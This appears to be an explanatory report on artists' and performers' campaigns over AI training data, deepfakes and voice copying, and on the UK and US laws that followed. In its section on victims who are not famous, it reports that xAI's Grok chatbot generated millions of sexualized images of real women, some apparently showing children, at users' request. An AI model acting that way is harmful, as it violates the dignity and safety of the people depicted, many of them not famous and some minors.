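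The artists' hearing on class certification and summary judgment will come more than four and a half years after they sued, and the judge has already moved it twice in 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). People have been able to generate pictures with Stable Diffusion throughout that time. Because the case has moved so slowly, anyone who wanted a quick rule on training had to persuade a legislature.

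### Celebrity pressure on one British bill

British copyright law has specific exceptions rather than a general fair use doctrine, and its exception for text and data mining covers only noncommercial research. In December 2024 the government asked for views on several options and said it preferred one that would let AI companies train on copyrighted work for commercial purposes unless the owner opted out.

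The creative industries disliked having to opt out to keep a right they already had. An opt-out may also be hard to use, because a photographer can put a notice on her own website but not on every fan page that has reposted her pictures.

On February 25, 2025, the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released a silent album called *Is This What We Want?* Newton-Rex organized the album, which consists of recordings of empty studios and concert halls. Its twelve track titles spell out "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". National newspapers ran matching front pages that day. They had a stake in the issue, since AI companies had trained on their articles too.

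Campaigners pressed their case through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill covering subjects such as digital identity and maps of underground pipes. In January 2025, Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords with no party affiliation and the director of the second *Bridget Jones* film, won a vote there by 145 to 126 to amend the bill. Her changes would have required AI companies to follow British copyright law when they collect material, even if they train their models abroad. The government used its majority in the elected House of Commons to remove them.

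Kidron returned in May with a narrower demand, that companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. More than 400 people, including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to accept it. Two days later, on May 12, the Lords backed her by 272 votes to 125. The Commons rejected the demand by 297 to 168, giving its possible cost to public funds as the formal reason. Ministers also argued that a decision should wait until they had studied the consultation. Elton John called them "absolute losers" on the BBC. The Lords voted for disclosure again by 287 to 118 on May 19 and by 242 to 116 on June 2, and the Commons refused each time.

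The Lords can delay a government bill, but by convention they do not block one indefinitely. They gave way in June, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law without Kidron's disclosure duty. Instead, sections 135 and 136 required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects. Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, describe this requirement as the compromise that ended the dispute.

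The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on March 18, 2026. The report acknowledged that most respondents had rejected the opt-out plan. Only 3% had supported it. The government no longer preferred the plan and proposed no other copyright exception in its place. A partner at the law firm HSF Kramer wrote in Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* that ministers had described the problem well but had failed to suggest a way forward. Ministers promised a consultation on digital replicas for the summer of 2026, according to Osborne Clarke.

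The campaign blocked the change it opposed but did not win the disclosure duty it wanted. Blocking was easier because it only required the government to do nothing. The victory also protects creators less than it seems to. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial, partly because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. A disclosure duty would have helped with that evidence.

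It is difficult to say how much of this the celebrities achieved. Kidron already had support in the Lords, where she won her first vote four weeks before the silent album came out. Her majority rose from 19 to 147 between January and May, after the album, the front pages and the letter, but many more peers voted in May, and her proposal had become more modest. Newspapers and trade bodies were also lobbying, and Osborne Clarke counted more than 11,500 responses to the consultation. AI developers told ministers that the options without a broad exception could make Britain less competitive (DLA Piper, 2026), and the government may have delayed simply because the two industries wanted different things. The celebrities' most plausible role was to turn a technical amendment into national news, which made it harder to override, but not too hard for a government with a large majority.

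### What the public thinks about consent and payment

Polls show public support for the creators, though the wording of the questions affects the results. In a 2024 poll for UK Music, which represents the British music industry, about 80% of adults agreed that the law should stop companies from training AI on an artist's music without permission. UK Music had an interest in the result, and few people will defend taking something without permission when the question mentions no downside to forbidding it.

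In early 2024, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about a milder demand, whether AI programs should have to credit the sources they rely on. Of those surveyed, 54% said yes, 14% said no and 32% were unsure. This suggests sympathy among people who have not thought about the issue much. It would be more useful to ask whether people would accept a worse or more expensive chatbot so that authors could refuse to have their work used or be paid for it.

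The 3% support for the British opt-out plan came from a consultation that people chose to answer, and those whose income depended on copyright had the strongest reason to respond. The figure therefore does not measure public opinion.

### The case for training without permission

The US Justice Department sided with the AI companies in a September 1, 2026 filing in the OpenAI cases. It argued that a model uses a text to learn language patterns, not to pass the author's expression on to readers. Law professor Matthew Sag agrees. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), he compares training to search engines and plagiarism detectors, which courts have allowed to copy whole works because the public never receives the copies. He also rejects the market dilution argument, arguing that copyright protects expression and does not shield authors from competitors.

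Rights holders reply that training is not transformative and that companies can already buy licenses for it. The Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners, made both arguments in its October 2026 brief in the OpenAI cases. Licenses matter because a company that could have bought one but didn't has deprived the owner of a sale. The American government is also less united than the Justice Department's filing implies. The Copyright Office has endorsed the dilution theory, and the filing surprised key agencies, as Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

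Cost is the strongest practical objection to requiring licenses. The Justice Department warned that if every developer had to pay for them, only the largest technology companies could afford to train models (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). Small businesses and people who cannot afford an illustrator might then pay more for AI tools or lose access to them. OpenAI has said that a model trained only on works whose copyright has expired would not meet people's needs. Sag says that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does for songs on the radio, but not for the billions of works that models learn from.

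The Anthropic settlement is a partial answer to Sag. The authors' lawyers listed nearly half a million books, and owners came forward for nine in ten. But books have titles, publishers and registration numbers, which most web pages and snapshots lack. A fee based on a developer's revenue would reduce the burden on small companies but would not help anyone find the owners of these works.

Some creators want to use AI tools. In September 2023, a group of artists who work with generative AI wrote to Congress to ask for a say in any new rules. The cultural historian Catherine Clarke, whom Horvitz quotes, says that language models produce exciting writing only when a skilled person guides them at length. These points are a good reply to anyone who wants to ban the tools but a weak one to the complaint about training, because an illustrator can enjoy using an image generator and still think its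 makers should have paid for the pictures.

### Did the campaign ever mention catastrophe?

The campaign's best-known texts are about property and pay. The silent album's titles, Newton-Rex's statement, the Authors Guild's letter and the British letter of May 2025 do not mention mass death or losing control of AI. Ortiz's requests to the Senate were about consent, credit and money. A few performers separately signed broader warnings but did not make them part of the copyright case.

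Copyright law rewards this focus on training data, because a plaintiff has to show that someone copied her work. The campaign's allies among publishers and record companies also had reason to focus on it, because they mostly want AI companies to become paying customers. Once a label has licensed its catalog to a song generator, its dispute is over and it has an interest in the product's success. Such a deal doesn't address the concerns of someone who fears that AI companies are building dangerous systems, since licensing the training data doesn't make a model safer.

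The campaigns over training data and catastrophic risk have the most in common on transparency. Kidron wanted companies to disclose what they had trained on, and many people worried about catastrophic risk also want companies to disclose more. But a list of the novels and songs used to train a model would be little help in judging how dangerous it is.

The other side brought national security into the dispute. The Justice Department told the court that AI is critical to American security and that a mistaken ruling on fair use would hold back its development. Opponents of AI safety rules make much the same argument, so musicians who only wanted to be paid ended up arguing against the claim that America must not slow AI down.

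## What happened when the voices and faces of famous people were copied?

Authors and illustrators complained that AI companies had copied their work. Actors and singers also had to worry about their faces and voices, which almost anyone could now imitate with an AI tool. Several imitations made international news between January 2024 and late 2026. Some led a company to change its product within days, while others led to little more than statements.

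### Taylor Swift, January 2024

The sexual images of Taylor Swift seem to have come from software that anyone could use. People on the message board 4chan and in a Telegram group were making sexual pictures of famous women, sometimes with Microsoft's image generator, Designer. Researchers had repeatedly seen abusers plan on Telegram and then post on X, according to Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images* (2024) reported that the detection firm Reality Defender found at least a couple of dozen different images of Swift, and that the most widely shared had a football theme.

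| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 6 | At least one of the images is already online |
| Wednesday, January 24 | The images spread on X, where one post stays up for about 17 hours |
| Friday, January 26 | The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, calls the images "alarming" |
| Saturday, January 27 | X confirms that it is blocking searches for Swift's name |
| Monday, January 29 | X restores the searches, and Microsoft says it has strengthened its safety systems |

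Nobody knows exactly how many people saw the fake nude images of Taylor Swift. One had 47 million views before X removed it, according to Jamaica Observer's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024), while Popular Science gave 45 million views and 24,000 reposts. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours. The outlets may have counted different posts or stopped counting at different times. X also counts repeat views, so the audience was smaller than the totals suggest.

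Without waiting for X to act, Swift's fans posted ordinary pictures of her under the hashtag #ProtectTaylorSwift to bury the fakes, and reported the accounts sharing the fakes. Some fans said these mass reports got the images removed, which is plausible but hard to check. The commotion may also have helped the images spread, because X listed a related phrase as a trending topic in some regions.

X suspended several accounts and, as an emergency measure, blocked searches for Swift's name. Users could get around the block by putting her name in quotation marks. It also hid legitimate posts about her and did nothing for other victims. Popular Science linked the slow response to X's loss of about 80% of its trust and safety engineers after Elon Musk bought the company.

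Microsoft did more, adding protections to Designer within days of 404 Media's report that people were using it to make such images (404 Media's *Microsoft Makes Swift Changes to AI Tool*). It did so even though it could not confirm that Designer had produced the Swift pictures, according to DT Next. Forum users soon complained that requests for Zendaya or Kylie Jenner produced only generic women, as B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* reported. Their complaints are better evidence of the change than Microsoft's own statement, since these users had no reason to make the company look good.

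The White House statement changed nothing by itself. Jean-Pierre said that social media companies made their own decisions about content but had an important role in enforcing their rules (Fortune, 2024). SiliconANGLE (2024) complained that the White House had treated deepfakes as worthy of a briefing only once Swift was the target.

### What the search figures measure

Google searches for "Taylor Swift AI" rose sharply in the last week of January 2024, according to Statista's *Interest in "Taylor Swift AI" on Google search* (2024). Interest was highest in the United States. On a scale where the American figure is 100, Canada reached 80 and China 51 (Statista). The weekly chart ends that month, so it doesn't show how quickly interest fell.

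Some of those people were reading the news and others were looking for the pictures, and the totals don't separate them. Tulga (2025), in *Deepfake Interest in South Korea*, examined South Koreans' Google searches about deepfakes from 2017 to August 2024. About 78% of the searches were for sexual content, mostly involving female celebrities. Daily interest peaked on March 19, 2018, after a deepfake video of the K-pop singer Kim Seol-hyun began circulating. The four national elections during the period had no noticeable effect on interest. In 2021, when police arrested many people over sexual deepfakes, "deepfake viewing punishment" became one of the year's most common searches.

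If Americans behaved similarly, part of the January jump came from people who wanted to see the images, which makes it a poor measure of concern. Digital Journal reported that Swift also ranked first among 195 celebrities in deepfake searches from September 2023 to September 2024. That ranking has the same flaw, and the company behind it sells an AI tool for job interviews.

### Scarlett Johansson and the voice called Sky

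In the 2013 film *Her*, a man falls in love with an AI system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. In September 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Johansson to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. That month the company gave ChatGPT five voices, including one called Sky. On May 13, 2024, it demonstrated a faster and more expressive version of ChatGPT using the Sky voice, and Altman posted only the word "her" on X.

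A week later, Johansson said in a statement that the voice was so similar to hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference. She said that Altman had contacted her agent two days before the demonstration to ask her to reconsider, but released the system before they could talk. Her lawyers had written to OpenAI twice to ask how it had made the voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky shortly before her statement.

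OpenAI said that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it had cast before Altman approached Johansson. The Washington Post supported this account after reviewing documents and recordings and interviewing the actress's agent. The casting call had not mentioned Johansson or the film. A laboratory at Arizona State University, working for NPR, compared Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. It found that Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the other actresses' voices were, although Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored higher.

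These findings are compatible, since two people can sound alike. If OpenAI hired the actress first, Sky was neither a clone of Johansson's voice nor a replacement found after she refused. But Altman had wanted Johansson's own voice, and his post invited the comparison, so she had reason to suspect that OpenAI was exploiting the resemblance.

Sky had been available for about eight months before the dispute. Some users had noticed that it sounded like Johansson, but the resemblance became a major story only after the demonstration, Altman's post and Johansson's statement. Heavy coverage lasted a week or two. Johansson did not sue, and the finished voice feature that OpenAI released that autumn did not include Sky. The actress who had recorded Sky lost her place in the product, although nobody had shown that she did anything except speak in her own voice.

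### A video with no company behind it

In February 2025 an AI-generated video showed Johansson, Jerry Seinfeld, Steven Spielberg and other Jewish celebrities wearing T-shirts that insulted the rapper Kanye West, who had been selling swastika shirts. Ori Bejerano, an Israeli who works with generative AI, had made the video without the celebrities' consent.

Johansson said that she had no tolerance for antisemitism, but that AI's potential to multiply hate speech was a far greater threat than any one person. She urged the American government to make laws limiting AI a top priority. Her warning was broader than her complaint about Sky because it concerned AI's effect on everyone, but it was still about hate speech and false images rather than catastrophe.

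The story faded sooner than the dispute over Sky. Many people who would condemn a sexual deepfake agreed with this video's message. An individual had made it, so reporters had no company to question about a product.

### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing its videos. A living person was supposed to appear only after recording a short sample and giving permission. The rules were looser for the dead, and owners of films and characters had to opt out with OpenAI. Users soon filled the app with clips of Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and characters from well-known films.

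They also generated the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his permission. One clip showed Michael Jackson taking a selfie with him. Cranston took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, he, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards against copying people who had not opted in, and Cranston thanked the company.

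Most people heard about Cranston's complaint and its resolution on the same day, so public anger over his case can't explain the change. He had a union and agencies that could negotiate for him, and OpenAI wanted good relations with Hollywood. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license characters to Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal excluded actors' faces and voices. Barmack (2026), in *When Pitt Fought Cruise*, credits the film industry with stifling Sora's rise.

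Public complaints had more influence on the rules about the dead. Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. On October 16, after users had made crude clips of King, OpenAI paused videos of him at his estate's request and said that representatives of other people who had recently died could ask for the same. Families therefore had to find out about the videos and object. Earlier that month, Altman had promised copyright owners more control over their characters. Within three weeks of the launch, OpenAI had changed or promised to change three policies, but only the company knew how reliably its new filters worked.

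### Tom Cruise fights Brad Pitt

On February 11, 2026, an Irish filmmaker typed two lines of text into Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The resulting video showed Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. Neither actor had consented, and the clip drew 1.3 million views on X within 48 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt* (2026). Other users made videos of Will Smith and of characters from *The Lord of the Rings*.

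Institutions led the protest. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale", and SAG-AFTRA objected to the copying of performers (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*). Disney and Paramount reportedly sent legal demands the same week (ACS, 2026). The fight clip's early audience was a small fraction of the Swift images' audience, but studios employ lawyers to watch for this kind of copying, so they didn't need the public to alert them.

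LexisNexis reported that ByteDance said it was taking steps to "strengthen current safeguards". That promise is not evidence that anything changed, unlike the complaints from frustrated Designer users. Two weeks after the clip appeared, Barmack argued that Hollywood could do little to retaliate against ByteDance.

In November the basketball player LeBron James sued the makers of an AI sports-betting app, alleging that they had advertised it with AI-generated images of him (gen-ai.news' *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App for Using AI-Generated Images of Him* (2026)). On November 30 Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench were among the signers of a letter asking the British government for a right to object to unauthorized replicas. Their union, Equity, said that more than 5,000 members had signed, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights*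 (2026).

The letter asked that the right cover politicians and the general public as well as performers. Its claim that no protections existed was too strong, since Britain had already made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of someone without their consent.

### Schoolgirls and other unknown victims

In a 2019 report the firm Deeptrace found that most victims of sexual deepfakes were Hollywood actors and South Korean singers. Easier tools later brought the same abuse into schools. In October 2023 girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that boys had circulated fake nude pictures of them. One of them, 14-year-old Francesca Mani, gave interviews and appeared with members of Congress in mid-January 2024, about a week before the Swift images spread. SiliconANGLE's complaint is therefore unfair to some legislators, who were already listening to a victim who was not famous.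 But the girls had to campaign for nearly three months to get that attention, while the White House commented on Swift's case within two days.

Deepfakes can also force a response when they harm many people who aren't famous. In South Korea in 2024, investigators found that sexual deepfakes circulating in chat groups linked to schools and universities had harmed at least 500 students in a single week. Police made arrests, and the government began drafting a law.

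A much larger case followed on X in late December 2025, when users began asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the total at about three million, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (SpaceDaily). Most of the people in the pictures were not famous. Authorities in France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil opened investigations, according to TechSpot (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

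Musk's company, xAI, first limited the feature to paying users, who could still use it to undress people in pictures (Futurism, 2026). On January 14, xAI announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that the restriction applied to all users (Bloomberg Government, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

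Around half of the images that outside researchers at AI Forensics sampled from the turn of the year showed people in minimal clothing, but the share had fallen below 10% by January 13–14 (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). Much of the drop therefore came on or before the day of the announcement. Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit images than X did. TechSpot reported that The Verge found people in Britain could still get sexualized edits of real women on X itself.

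X blocked searches for Taylor Swift within three days. It took more than two weeks to stop Grok on the platform from digitally undressing women who were not famous, and did so only after several governments had intervened.

### Why some cases spread

Fame alone did not guarantee a response, and Johansson and Swift drew a far stronger one in 2024 than they had before. Pornographic face-swaps of celebrities had circulated since a Reddit user released software for making them in November 2017 (The Conversation). Johansson was a frequent target, and in 2018 she told the Washington Post that trying to protect herself was basically a lost cause. Swift had been targeted with fake sexual content in her early twenties, more than a decade before the images on X, according to NSVRC's *Taylor Swift and the Dangers of Deepfake Pornography* (2024).

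One difference was that the harm was now linked to named companies. Reddit closed the forum in 2018, but it couldn't recall software that anonymous people were already sharing. Designer, ChatGPT and Sora belonged to companies with reputations and business partners to protect, and reporters could ask those companies what they intended to do. Grok caused an international scandal without a famous victim at its center, which suggests that having a company to blame matters a great deal. The 2025 video involving Johansson had a very famous victim but no company to blame, and it led to little. There are too few cases to do more than suggest a pattern.

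Organized fans made the Swift case bigger and may have pushed X to act faster. But they had no clear part in the Sky, Cranston or Seedance disputes, where the pressure came from agents, lawyers and trade bodies. Fans probably help most when a platform must remove something quickly, and least in negotiations over how a model works.

Attention to deepfakes had risen and fallen before. After fake videos of Mark Zuckerberg and the politician Nancy Pelosi appeared in 2019, YouTube users debated the dangers at length, but by mid-2021 interest was waning and comments were becoming friendlier (*Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023)). Awareness was high again by June 2024, when Sippy, Enock and colleagues surveyed 1,403 British adults for *Behind the Deepfake* (2024). Half had seen a deepfake of an entertainer, about a third had seen one of a politician, and over 90% worried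 that deepfakes would add to child sexual abuse material online. In a 2022 survey of eight countries, 71% did not know what a deepfake was. The Swift and Johansson cases may have contributed to the difference, but so did better software and a British election campaign, and the two surveys questioned different populations.

The companies' fixes for celebrities often did little for anyone else. An image generator can draw Zendaya from her name alone because it was trained on many captioned photographs of her. It cannot do this for a particular schoolgirl in New Jersey, so a boy who wants a fake nude of her uploads her photo to an app that makes such images. Blocking famous names, as Microsoft appears to have done, does not stop him. The restriction on Grok was more useful to her because it covered photographs of any real person.

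## Did laws on deepfakes and voice copying follow the famous cases?

American legislators passed more than 200 laws on deepfakes, most of them after the sexual images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024. The timing alone doesn't show that the scandal led to these laws, because many of the bills were older than it and most of the laws deal with subjects that performers were not campaigning about.

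### How many laws, and when

State legislators introduced an average of 28 deepfake bills a year from 2019 to 2023. In 2024, they had introduced 294 by late June, Yanora (2024) reported in *Ballotpedia launches Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Legislation Tracker*. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 174 laws passed from 2019 to July 10, 2025, 82% of them in 2024 or 2025.

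The pace has since slowed a little. States enacted 58 deepfake laws in the first seven months of 2026, down from 64 in the same period of 2025, according to *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026). This is probably because few states still lack a deepfake law. Together, these figures imply a total of about 240 laws, 87% of them passed since the start of 2024.

The number of laws surged mainly because legislators wrote far more bills. The share that passed changed little. From 2019 to 2023, legislators passed about 31 of roughly 140 bills, or 22%. By mid-2024 they had passed 52 of that year's 294 bills, or 18%. By July 2025 they had passed 64 of about 335, or 19%, counting bills carried over from 2024. The last two rates would have risen somewhat by December, since some legislatures were still meeting.

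### What the laws are about

| States with a law on | June 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 29 | 32 | 45 | 48 |
| Political deepfakes | 17 | 21 | 28 | 33 |

Of the 64 laws that states passed in the first half of 2025, 42 dealt with sexual deepfakes, nine with technology companies and eight with politics. Ballotpedia's category for property, labor and creative rights, the closest match to what actors and musicians wanted, was not among the three most common.

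Many of the laws counted as sexual deepfake laws cover images of children, and laws of that kind have a much longer history. In 1996 Congress banned computer-generated images that appeared to show minors in sexual conduct. The Supreme Court found parts of that law too broad in 2002, and Congress passed a narrower version the next year. Some states have had similar wording since the 1990s. A legislator who added "AI-generated" to an old child protection law in 2025 may not have been responding to the Taylor Swift case.

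Laws on deepfakes of adults also predate the scandal. California, Texas and Virginia passed the first state deepfake laws in 2019, according to *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025). The table of state laws in WashU Law's *Explicit Images* lists a 2021 Hawaii law on intimate images and a 2023 Louisiana law on deepfakes.

### Elections had their own famous victims

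On January 21, 2024, three days before the Swift images spread on X, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls and that year's presidential election gave legislators reasons unrelated to performers to regulate political deepfakes.

According to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes in June 2026. Twenty-eight of those states require a disclosure, so a fabricated advertisement can often keep circulating if it carries a warning. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some election deepfakes even with a warning. Ballotpedia's higher total of 33 includes two states whose laws are no longer in effect.

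California tried to go further after a famous case, but lost in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, posted a fake campaign advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. Elon Musk reposted it, and Governor Gavin Newsom promised to make such videos illegal. Legislators had introduced AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election material for 120 days before a vote, months before the video appeared. Newsom signed it on September 17, and Kohls sued the same day.

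Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law two weeks later, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", and blocked it permanently in August 2025. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* describes the case and a related ruling that California could not enforce AB 2655 against X and the video site Rumble. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and Mendez ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. California appealed. In September 2026 another judge found that Montana's disclaimer rule for negative political ads made with AI was probably unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

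### The sexual image laws in Congress

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the main federal law on sexual deepfakes. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

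The sponsors of the Take It Down Act, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, built their case around teenagers. Elliston Berry of Texas was 14 when a classmate used an AI app to make fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat. The pictures stayed up for nearly nine months, until Cruz's office intervened. Berry and New Jersey student Francesca Mani both campaigned for the bill. Its most famous supporter was Melania Trump, who held an event with victims in March 2025. The House passed the bill by 409 to 2 in April, and President Donald Trump signed it in May.

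The law also fits the teenagers' problem much better than Swift's. The most viewed post of the Swift images stayed up for about 17 hours, so X would have met the 48-hour deadline even if Swift had complained immediately. Berry could have avoided most of her nine-month wait under the same deadline.

The DEFIANCE Act is more closely tied to Swift. It would let the person shown in a sexual deepfake sue for at least $150,000 anyone who made it, shared it, or had it and intended to share it. Victims of real intimate images had been able to sue in federal court since 2022, but it was unclear whether the law covered fakes. Senator Dick Durbin and three colleagues introduced the bill on January 30, 2024, six days after the fake images of Swift spread, and Durbin named her in announcing it.

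The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act that July without a recorded vote, but the House did not take it up. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, during the scandal over Grok, and Paris Hilton came to the Capitol that month to support it. The bill still wasn't law at the end of September, when Cruz described TAKE IT DOWN as the only major AI bill this Congress had enacted.

### Tennessee and California protect performers

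Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act of 2024 was the first state law written mainly to protect musicians from AI. The state had given people rights over their names and likenesses since 1984, partly because of disputes over who controlled Elvis Presley's image after his death. The act extended those rights to voices and made people liable for offering software whose main purpose is to copy a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A record company can sue on behalf of a singer it has under exclusive contract, which helps explain why labels as well as singers wanted the law.

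Governor Bill Lee announced the bill on January 10, 2024, two weeks before the Swift images spread. A 2023 song that used cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd had already alarmed the music industry, drawing millions of plays before streaming services removed it. Singers and songwriters supported the bill in the legislature, which passed it unanimously. Lee signed it in March at a bar in Nashville, with country singers Luke Bryan and Chris Janson beside him.

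California's two replica laws came from the same campaign as the 2023 actors' contract. SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 2602, which concerns contracts. For example, a voice actor with no lawyer or union might sign a form letting a company use a copy of his voice "for any purpose". If the company then uses the copy for work he would otherwise have done in person, he can have that part of the contract declared unenforceable because it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses. The union's contract with the studios also requires such a description, so the law extends part of what union actors won to people outside the union.

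The protection doesn't apply if a lawyer negotiated the clause for the performer, or if a union contract covers replicas. It also doesn't stop a company from hiring someone else when a performer refuses to be copied, which was the main complaint of the actors who voted against the 2023 deal.

AB 1836 requires the heirs' consent to use a digital replica of a dead celebrity in films, television programs and songs for 70 years after the death, and sets minimum damages of $10,000. It has exceptions for news, satire and documentaries. California already let heirs control the use of a dead celebrity's image in advertising, but largely exempted films, television programs and songs. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in January 2024. Newsom signed both bills at SAG-AFTRA's offices on September 17, the same day as the election laws, and they took effect at the start of 2025. They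 did not stop Sora users from making clips of Robin Williams nine months later.

### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The bill that performers have wanted most in Washington is the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe). It would give everyone in the country a property right in their own voice and appearance, which would let them sue over realistic copies of themselves in many settings (Byte Back, 2026). A typical deepfake law instead bans a kind of content, such as sexual images.

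U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) covers new, computer-generated and highly realistic representations that people can readily identify as a particular person. It would therefore not cover ordinary impressions by a human mimic or a crude cartoon. A person could license the right it would create but not sell it while alive, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). After death, the right could pass to heirs and others and would end no later than 70 years afterward, as Manfredi (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*.

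Suppose a singer finds a song on a video site that uses a copy of her voice but that she never recorded. She could sue whoever made or posted it. She could also notify the site, which would then know that she had not authorized the copy and would have to remove it or risk liability. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, compares this procedure to the one for pirated music and films under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The singer would not need a lawyer to get the song removed, which matters much more to someone who isn't famous.

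The 2026 version of the bill also gives the person who posted the song a way to object. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The poster sends the site a written notice with a signature that a notary has witnessed, a phone number and an address.
2. The notice states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and explains why. For instance, the song might not be a replica, or it might be a parody that the bill exempts.
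3. The poster agrees that the singer can sue in federal court.
4. If the site decides to put the song back, it sends the singer a copy of the notice and waits at least 14 days.
5. If the singer sues in that time, the song stays down. Otherwise the site restores it.

A poster who knowingly gives false reasons in such a notice could owe $25,000 or the actual damages plus fees, whichever is greater.

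The bill would block future state laws on digital replicas but preserve rights to sue that existed on January 2, 2025. Donaldson cites the ELVIS Act as a law that would survive. California's replica laws took effect one day before the cutoff, so they would probably survive too. Washington State's broad likeness law, which Goldman (2026) described in *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law*, came more than a year after the cutoff and might not. The law firm O'Melveny says an earlier version of the bill also exempted state laws on sexual and election deepfakes. That exemption would protect most of the roughly 240 laws in Ballotpedia's count.

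### From a draft in 2023 to a blocked vote in 2026

Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Thom Tillis released the first draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023, during the actors' strike. They held a hearing on it in April 2024 with six witnesses, including the singer FKA twigs. She told the senators that she had made an AI version of herself to talk to fans in several languages, and that she should be the one to decide what it did. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA described a deepfake video in which he appeared to urge members to reject the contract he had negotiated.

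The senators formally introduced the bill that July, about ten weeks after Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice and called for legislation. It did not pass, and they reintroduced it in April 2025. At the press conference, according to The Hollywood Reporter, the sponsors said they expected it to pass this time, and Klobuchar cited the progress of TAKE IT DOWN. The country singer Martina McBride testified for the bill a month later. The bill made no further progress that year.

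More than 20 artists took part in a roundtable on the subject in April 2026, according to IPWatchdog, and the sponsors introduced a revised bill on May 20. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (Hollabaugh, 2026) reports that Randy Travis, a country singer who lost most of his speech after a stroke, appeared in Washington with his wife, Mary, to promote the bill. In 2024 Travis had released a song that used an AI copy of his voice, made with his consent. His case made it easier for the bill's supporters to argue that they did not oppose the technology.

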